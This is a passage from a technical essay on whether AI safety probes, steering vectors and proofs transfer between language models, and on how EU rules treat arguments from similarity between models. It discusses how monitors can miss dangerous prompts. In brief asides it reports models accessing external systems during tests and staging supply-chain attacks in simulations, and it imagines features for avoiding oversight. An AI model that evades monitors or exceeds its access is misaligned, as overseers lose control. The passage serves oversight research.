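Suppose the mean squared error is 0.04 and the margin is at least 1 on every input. The verdict then changes on at most 0.04/1² = 4% of inputs. If the probe was wrong on 2% of inputs in A, it is wrong on at most 6% in B. If 3% of inputs instead had a margin below 1, that bound would rise to 9%.

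The mean squared error in this calculation is the average squared length of the whole error vector, but many programs report the average per coordinate. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, a per-coordinate error of 0.04 adds up to about 164, which makes the bound useless.

An auditor with only one probe could skip the calculation, run both models on a sample of prompts and count how often the probe's verdict changes. However, the bound covers every probe with a sufficient margin, including probes that nobody has trained yet.

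### What the 4% leaves out

The 4% is an average over the distribution the auditor sampled, and the bound doesn't determine which inputs make up the 4%. If 1% of prompts are dangerous, the verdict could change on all of them. An attacker can look for such prompts, and a new kind of user can change the distribution. The true average may also be higher than the sample average because, as in a panel audit, a sample will usually miss a large error that occurs only on very rare inputs.

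The bound also applies only to the probe's reading. If the reading indicates that a prompt asks for help with a weapon, it describes the prompt and is just as useful in B. But if the auditor relied on the probe because a high score predicted that A would refuse, the translated probe uses B's activations to predict what A would do, rather than what B would do.

To predict what B would do, the auditor also has to know how often the two models act alike. Suppose the probe predicts A's refusals correctly on 98% of prompts, translation changes up to 4% of the probe's verdicts, and the two models act differently on 30% of prompts. The translated probe is then guaranteed to predict B's refusals correctly on only 100 − 2 − 4 − 30 = 64% of prompts. The 30% depends on what the later layers do, so the auditor can't get it from the map and has to observe B's replies.

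### Maps between models of one family

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. Each map multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a fixed vector. They trained the maps for the two directions together, with a penalty for failing to undo each other. They then tested the maps by stitching the two models together. The table shows how much stitching raised the prediction loss of the model that supplied the later layers.

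| Models | Smaller model feeds larger | Larger model feeds smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 11% | 9.1% |
| Gemma-2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 39% | 8.3% |

An auditor who has checked a probe on the smaller model needs the translation in the last column, which has the lower losses. The larger model's layer has more dimensions, so the map must discard some directions, and a probe from the smaller model can't detect anything that the larger one represents only in those directions. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. If so, the map could easily discard the representation of a specialised dangerous skill that only the larger model has.

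Features related to sentence structure, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features related to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly.

Chen and colleagues also tested probes on eight classification tasks. On average, a probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia was about as accurate on the larger model's translated activations as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Probes that used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder beat probes that used randomly chosen features on most tasks, but they did badly on tasks about programming code and human languages unless the researchers retrained them. None of these tests involved a safety-related feature.

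### A truthfulness probe in three model families

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) ran the test closest to a safety monitor in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They fitted maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which come from different developers, using 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts. They then transferred probes that separate true from false answers to a set of test questions, and others that detect whether a review is positive.

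A truthfulness probe estimated on the model itself scored a true answer above a false one in 96–97% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Across both concepts, the transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance accuracy. A probe that starts at 96% would therefore rank 87–92% of pairs correctly after transfer, making two to three times as many errors as before.

The Markov bound could not have guaranteed even that. On the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, the maps explained only 13–47% of the variance in the activations. If we scale A's activations so that their average squared distance from the mean is 1, the best map has a mean squared error of 0.53. A probe that flags half of the texts can't have a margin above 1 on every text, so the bound allows the verdict to change on at least 53% of them.

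The probes probably did better because most of the error was in directions that don't affect their output. An auditor can therefore measure the error along a probe's direction w, which is w·e(x), instead of the whole error. If an error of 0.53 were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, only about 0.00013 would lie along w. Even with a margin of 0.1, the verdict would then change on at most 1.3% of inputs. However, the auditor has to repeat the measurement for every probe.

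A monitor also needs a threshold, which Sadeghi and Becker didn't test. They measured only whether true answers score higher than false ones, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Their probe also detects false statements in a text, not whether a model is lying. They used a single truthfulness dataset and cite earlier work in which truthfulness probes generalised poorly across datasets.

Another of their probes comes closer to predicting conduct. Before a model answers a factual question, the probe predicts whether all six of the model's attempts will fail. The labels come from each model's own answers, and the models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer. Even so, transferred probes kept 89–96% of the above-chance performance of the new model's own probe. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, by contrast, a transferred probe for correct answers barely beat guessing.

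The likely reason is that most of the failures were cases where the model said it didn't know. The probe may mainly have recognised questions about obscure subjects, which are hard for any model. A prediction about behaviour can therefore transfer when the prompt largely determines what every model will do. This may be true of refusals of blatantly harmful requests, but developers' choices matter more for borderline ones.

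### Transferring an intervention

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, for example to make its answers more truthful. If the matrix M maps A's activations into B's space, a steering vector v in A becomes Mv in B. Transferring a probe requires a map in the opposite direction. If the matrix N maps B's activations into A's space, a probe with weights w in A has weights Nᵀw in B, as in the identifiability theorem, and only the threshold shifts by a constant. Because the two transfers use different matrices, one can work better than the other.

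In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, probes usually transferred better than steering vectors. They compared steering vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. Transferred vectors had 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own vector, and in 11 of 12 comparisons this share was smaller than the corresponding share for probes. This is at best a tendency, because nine of the comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance, and all 12 involve the same three models. Poor maps between the models may also explain some of the loss.

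Even within one model, a good probe may be a poor steering vector, so an auditor who has verified a direction for monitoring can't assume that it also works for control. At the setting where truthfulness probes worked best, steering with the probe's direction had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with a simpler vector, the difference between the average activations for true and false answers.

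Chen and colleagues used steering to change the language of a model's replies. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the model's own vector for German produced German replies 85% of the time, compared with 83% for a vector transferred from the 2-billion-parameter model. For Greek, the figures were 87% and 4%. For French, the transferred vector worked better than the model's own, at 69% compared with 9%. Vectors for languages that are common in web text generally transferred better. Safety vectors might fail in the same way on subjects or languages that were rare in the text used to fit the map.

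Vectors for following formatting instructions also transferred weakly. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they fitted their maps on text without the markers that separate turns in a chat. Assistants receive these markers in every conversation, so an auditor should fit the map on chat transcripts as well as ordinary text.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a map between two models using their unembeddings instead of their activations. Steering vectors transferred with this map from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter model mostly had effects similar to those of the original vectors. The method requires the two sets of unembeddings to have similar orientations, which is more plausible within one model family.

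The most direct evidence for refusals is still Wu and Che's reference-panel experiment, in which features found in other models raised the refusal rates of Mistral and Qwen on harmful prompts. An auditor who relies on such a transfer should test the map between models on concepts that were not used to fit it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) does this by fitting a rotation on one set of words and steering with other words that have different stems. It uses a random direction and a scrambled rotation as controls.

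### Translation without matching texts

All the activation maps described so far need texts that both models have read. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed this requirement for text-embedding models. Their method, vec2vec, receives a million vectors from each of two models, but the texts behind the two sets are different. It learns a translation that meets three conditions:

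- A second network can't tell translated vectors from the target model's real ones.
- Translating a vector there and back returns roughly the original.
- Texts that were similar before translation are still similar afterwards.

Jha and colleagues tested the translation by comparing each translated vector with 8,192 real ones and picking the closest. On the kind of text used in training, the closest vector belonged to the right text 82–100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. This is strong evidence that these models share a geometry, because the method learned without any examples of matching vectors.

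On medical records, translations between some pairs of related models still matched every text, but those between the worst pairs were right only 1% of the time. For translations from the model GTR to the model E5, accuracy fell from 84% on familiar text to 1% on medical records, while average cosine similarity with the correct vector, the usual measure of closeness, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The medical records' vectors are probably so close together that a translation can be near the correct one but no nearer to it than to the others. A baseline method reached a similarity of 0.93 on the same records but matched almost none of them correctly.

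Even the best average similarity on familiar text, 0.92, is not very high for a monitor. With the vectors scaled to length 1, it corresponds to a mean squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.92 = 0.16. For a probe with a margin of 0.5, the Markov bound then guarantees only that the verdict changes on at most 64% of inputs.

Training was also unreliable. With two unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed training budget, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. Translation between CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, and some other models failed almost completely in both directions. An auditor can normally run both models on the same texts, so they have little reason to use vec2vec, but its failures are a reason not to judge any map by average similarity.

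### Carrying over a proof

Instead of testing a sample, a formal method can prove a property for every input in a stated region. Suppose classifier A has been proved to score the correct class at least m higher than any other class throughout the region. If each of classifier B's scores stays within D of A's throughout the region, and 2D is less than m, then B also chooses the correct class there. The factor of 2 is needed because B's score for the correct class could be D lower than A's while another class's score is D higher.

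This argument is about outputs, so it carries over what the classifier does as well as what a monitor reads. It also covers rare inputs, because D is a maximum, not an average. Proving that D is small is the difficult part.

A hypothetical network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its output is twice the first neuron plus the second. An edited copy uses a weight of 2.01 instead of 2. A reordered copy has the same neurons and weights in the opposite order, so it computes the same function as the original.

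One way to bound the difference is to find each network's possible range of outputs and subtract. Another is to track the difference between corresponding neurons from layer to layer. The table shows the bounds when both methods assume, for simplicity, that neurons vary independently.

| Compared with the original | Subtracting the ranges | Tracking the differences | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|
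| Edited copy | −3 to 3.01 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.01 |
| Reordered copy | −3 to 3 | −4 to 4 | 0 |

Tracking differences works very well for the edited copy because nearly everything cancels. For the reordered copy, it works worse than the cruder method because it compares unrelated neurons.

Nobody can reorder the neurons of two separately trained networks so that they match, as was possible with the reordered copy. Even GPT-2 models that differ only in their random seed have few neurons with close counterparts. Separately trained networks also disagree on some inputs, and no method can prove a bound D smaller than their actual disagreement.

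Even when one model is an edited copy of the other, the bound on the difference between them can grow rapidly with depth. If each layer can at most double a difference, a difference of 0.001 after the first layer can grow to about 0.5 by the tenth and to more than 500,000 by the thirtieth. The real difference may be far smaller, but these bounds can't establish that.

In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) verify properties that relate two runs of the same network, such as fairness, which requires that two people who differ only in an attribute such as age get the same decision. They use self-composition, which means placing the network beside a copy of itself and analysing the pair as one larger network. In principle, a different network could replace the copy.

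Their definition of the property would also be useful for comparing models. They require the two runs to give the same class only if the network's confidence in the first is above a level κ. Without this exception almost every classifier would fail, because some inputs always lie right beside a boundary between classes. Two networks would rarely have exactly the same boundaries, so a comparison of A and B needs a similar exception:

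for every x in the region, if A's confidence is above κ, then A and B give the same class

Athavale and colleagues used binary search to find the lowest confidence threshold, κ, at which their property holds. An auditor could report a comparison in the same form, for instance that B agrees with A whenever A is more than 90% confident. Confidence is computed with the softmax function, which existing verification tools did not support, so Athavale and colleagues replaced it with a linear approximation whose error they could bound.

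The method was evaluated on four networks. It is designed for feed-forward classifiers with ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Putting two networks side by side doubles the number of neurons, but the worst-case difficulty grows much faster. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of neurons switched on and off, and a pair of them has up to 2⁶⁰⁰. Verification tools can rule out many combinations at once, but even GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons, as well as attention layers that this method doesn't cover.

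A developer who compresses a small verified classifier by rounding its weights could realistically reuse the original proof. A new classifier trained from scratch would probably be easier to verify directly, because that means analysing one network instead of two.

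## Do current safety rules accept an argument from similarity to another model?

European rules for AI already allow a safety case to draw on the record of a similar system under certain conditions. Companies in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to persuade regulators that their systems are safe, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). An AI developer may have to do the same for a new model even if it can't prove that the model behaves like an older one.

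### The European provision on similar models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, although following it isn't conclusive evidence. Its Safety and Security chapter requires companies to assess every such model for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also assess any other risks they identify.

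Some duties become lighter if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk. A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, has received the report.
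2. The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models and for any model whose weights and other necessary information the developer can access.
3. The developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question.
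2. It doesn't score higher than the reference on any of the relevant quick benchmarks, except by an amount "within a negligible margin of error".
3. The developer knows of no difference in characteristics such as architecture, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

The developer may ignore small capability gains that don't materially raise the risk, but has to leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

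The benchmark condition limits this rule to models behind the frontier. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Siméon Campos describes a developer that trains three Claude models together: Opus, the largest, then Sonnet and Haiku. The developer demonstrates that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. A more capable successor to Opus could not qualify in the same way because its scores would be higher, but an argument from convergence would be most useful for that model.

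The Act may soon cover many models that are behind the frontier. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had expected the duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the Act's threshold for training compute could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

The provision makes sense for misuse, whether or not the models have similar representations. If Sonnet can do nothing dangerous that Opus can't, and its safeguards are as strong, an attacker gains little by switching to Sonnet. The provision is harder to justify for loss of control, because a less capable model can be more inclined to break rules. Unless one of the benchmarks measures such inclinations, the Code covers them only through the differences a developer knows about. AISI's tests of OpenAI's models suggest that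 these inclinations can differ even between successive releases.

Small allowances could also add up. If each model could score one percentage point above its reference and then become the reference for the next, the tenth model could score nine points above the first. The Code seems to prevent this by requiring a recent reference to have completed the full assessment. However, it doesn't specify whether a model that skipped some steps because of its similarity to another counts as having completed it.

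### Which duties become lighter?

A developer whose model qualifies gets four exemptions:

- It doesn't need independent external evaluators to test the model for that risk.
- It doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards.
- It doesn't have to send the AI Office an updated report every six months, provided that the model qualifies for every risk the developer identified.
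- It doesn't have to publish a summary of the model's report.

The developer still has to look for risks, run its own evaluations, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It also has to justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. But the exemptions reduce outside scrutiny, and outsiders may be the most likely to notice a fault that the developer's models share. The developer no longer has to publish the summary either, so the public may not learn how often developers rely on the provision.

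If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or meet all the requirements it had skipped. For example, if a reference model lost its status in January because researchers found a dangerous flaw, a developer relying on it could keep following the lighter requirements until July.

Other parts of the Code could require action sooner. A serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" can be a reason to update a report. A similar model is one that the developer assumes to have materially similar capabilities, tendencies and access to tools. Similarity to another model can therefore be evidence against a model's safety as well as for it, which is sensible because models often share faults.

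### Do internal representations play any part?

The European Commission's conditions for similar models don't mention representations. Activations appear only in a passage about the access evaluation teams should have, which may include activations and raw outputs "as appropriate".

A developer could still submit a comparison of representations. The list of characteristics to compare begins with "such as", so it isn't exhaustive, and new methods are welcome under the Code's opening principles if they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. But every condition has to be met, so similar representations could strengthen the claim that there are no relevant differences, but they couldn't make up for a higher benchmark score.

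The Future of Life Institute's web copy words two of the conditions differently. It requires benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities, and it omits architecture and access to tools from the list of characteristics. That wording would give a developer less reason to compare how the models are built, let alone what happens inside them.

Evidence about representations can also count against a model. A developer might compare activations and find that the new model has an unusual group of features for avoiding oversight, which become active during ordinary tasks. Because a comparison can reveal differences like this, which could raise the risk, developers have an incentive not to make one. The required safety margin only partly offsets this incentive, because a developer can't easily estimate how much a comparison would have found. If regulators want to use convergence as evidence,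 they should require developers to make the comparison and report unfavourable results, at least where the developer has both models' weights.

### How developers use earlier models

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the European Code and a California law on frontier AI. It lists "insights from other deployed models" as one input to a risk assessment, along with the new model's own evaluations, outside research, expert advice and incident investigations. Every model covered by the framework undergoes a set of evaluations before deployment, so evidence from earlier models supplements new tests.

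OpenAI also treats the capabilities found in one round of those tests as a lower bound, since better prompting or tools may reveal more. It has treated a model as having reached a higher risk threshold when it couldn't rule that out. By that standard, similarity to a safe model would have to rule out a dangerous capability, which would be hard to do with a neighbour-overlap score.

An assessment can also become outdated while a model is in use. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to considering at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting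 some of its rules after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests.

In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence that Astra improved on those tasks. To conclude that Astra is safe, we would also have to know that Sol was safe enough and that the tasks cover the situations that matter. Astra had a higher rate of supply-chain attacks than Sol in AISI's simulation, which is a good reason to doubt that the tasks cover those situations. Astra could hardly count as "similarly safe or safer" than Sol for cyberattacks.

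Similarity to another model can also be evidence that a model is dangerous. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, includes a risk tier for models that could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had decided, as a precaution, that their models might have reached this level of capability. The template places any model with similar scores on biological benchmarks in the same tier by default, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise.

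This presumption is easier to defend than its opposite. If it's wrong, the developer has taken some unnecessary precautions, whereas wrongly presuming that a model is safe may let people get help with a weapon.

Claude Opus 4 could serve as either a safe reference or an example of possible danger. It meets one of the conditions for a safe reference because it was on the market before the Code came out, and METR's template uses it as an example of possible danger. These uses are compatible because similar capabilities suggest that a new model could do similar harm, while similar safeguards suggest that the developer can keep the risk acceptable. An argument based on shared representations would have to specify whether it is about capabilities or safeguards. For example, a shared representation of chemistry is probably better evidence of similar capabilities than of similar safeguards.

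### What aircraft and chemicals have that models lack

Under aviation type certification, a manufacturer shows through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that a design meets the safety requirements. The aviation authority approves the design and oversees production so that each aircraft matches it. An individual aircraft then needs evidence that it conforms to the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely, rather than a repeat of the full design tests.

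Controlled manufacture justifies the inference from the tested aircraft to the next one. If the manufacturer changes the design, it needs approval, and a sufficiently extensive change requires a new type certificate. The same inference applies to faults, so when an authority finds a dangerous defect that probably exists in other aircraft of the same type, it can order inspections or repairs of all of them.

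Exact copies of one AI model have this kind of link, and a developer can check it more easily than an aircraft manufacturer can. If two files of weights are identical, so are the networks, although different tools or instructions can still change what they do. Separately trained models have no such link, even if they share a training recipe, because a recipe doesn't fix the result closely enough to serve as the approved design. Even the small Pythia models that differed only in their random seed disagreed on more than a third of individual answers.

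Chemical regulators accept a looser kind of similarity. In read-across, a company uses test results for one substance to predict the toxicity of another with a similar structure. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, allows this if the company can justify expecting similar effects. For example, the body quickly breaks down the solvent butyl acetate into butanol and acetic acid, so studies of butanol can help predict some of butyl acetate's effects. This mechanism justifies the prediction because both substances expose the body to butanol.

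Similar structure alone isn't enough to establish safety. The alcohols methanol and ethanol differ by only one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, but the body turns methanol into formic acid, which can cause blindness, and ethanol into acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. A score for overall structural similarity would miss this difference in toxicity.

For monitors, the error bound on a transferred probe provides part of such a mechanism. Researchers have no comparable account of behavior, because a model's later layers determine what it does with a shared representation, much as metabolism determines what the body does with an alcohol.

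| Practice | What justifies the inference | Do separately trained models have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type certification | Controlled manufacture to one approved design | No, only exact copies do |
| Read-across | A mechanism linking structure to effect | In part for monitors, not for conduct |
| EU provision on similar models | No greater capability and no weaker safeguards | Sometimes, but rarely a new frontier model |

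Read-across is the better template for an argument from convergence, because it doesn't require two substances to be copies. It also suggests that researchers should change the shared feature and check whether the model's behavior changes as predicted, which would add more than another similarity score. Wu and Che's experiments with refusal features were a step toward this, but they didn't establish whether the models normally rely on those features.

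### A skeleton of the case

A safety case based on convergence is most plausible when its claim is narrow. Suppose a developer wants to deploy model B in a chat service, without access to other tools, and monitor it with a probe that researchers have already tested on four other models. The main claim would be that the probe catches enough requests for help with weapons, and staff respond quickly enough, to keep the risk from those requests acceptable. The developer would have to define "enough" numerically beforehand.

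The table breaks this claim into parts. The rows on sharing, fixing and membership correspond to the three premises of the argument from convergence.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| **Use:** the case covers the actual service | A description of the users, languages and tools | A new tool, language or group of users |
| **Reference:** the probe works in the four studied models | Error rates on labelled prompts, including attacks | A flaw in the tests or in the probe |
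| **Sharing:** B has the representation that the probe reads | Similarity above chance, and a small translation error on dangerous prompts and harmless lookalikes | Further training of B, or an error above the agreed limit |
| **Fixing:** the shared representation makes the probe work in B | Probe scores far enough from the threshold to absorb the measured error | Attacks that move dangerous prompts across the threshold |
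| **Membership:** B is comparable to the studied models | Architecture, data, training method and capabilities within limits set in advance | A new training method, or capabilities beyond those limits |
| **Common failures:** the models don't share a serious blind spot | Tests of B by outsiders, using attacks that nobody used to build the probe | An attack that evades the probe in any of the five models |
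| **Response:** staff can act on the warnings | Trials with realistic numbers of warnings | More warnings than the staff can handle |

Convergence supports only some of these rows. If the claim in the sharing row doesn't hold, the developer can collect labelled prompts and train a new probe on B, which takes more work but leaves the rest of the case intact. If the claim in the row on common failures doesn't hold, more similarity won't help, because the other models would miss the same problems.

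The case does not show whether B would refuse the requests. To establish this, the developer would need to show that B's refusals depend on the representation the probe measures, and to observe B's replies to a wide range of requests. The membership row would also become harder to defend, because refusal training differs between companies and changes between releases.

The last column also matters for compliance, because the European Commission's Code requires a developer to report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines the justification, it has to complete a new full assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Under the skeleton above, further training that altered B's activations would therefore require the developer to repeat the comparison, even if B's benchmark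 scores stayed the same.

Someone other than the developer should check the safety case. For a model that could greatly speed up AI research, METR's template requires a safety case that both a governance board and an outside organisation have approved. A convergence argument needs outside review at least as much, because the developer chooses the reference models, the layer and the measure of similarity, and a favourable choice of any one of them could hide a difference between the models that matters for safety.
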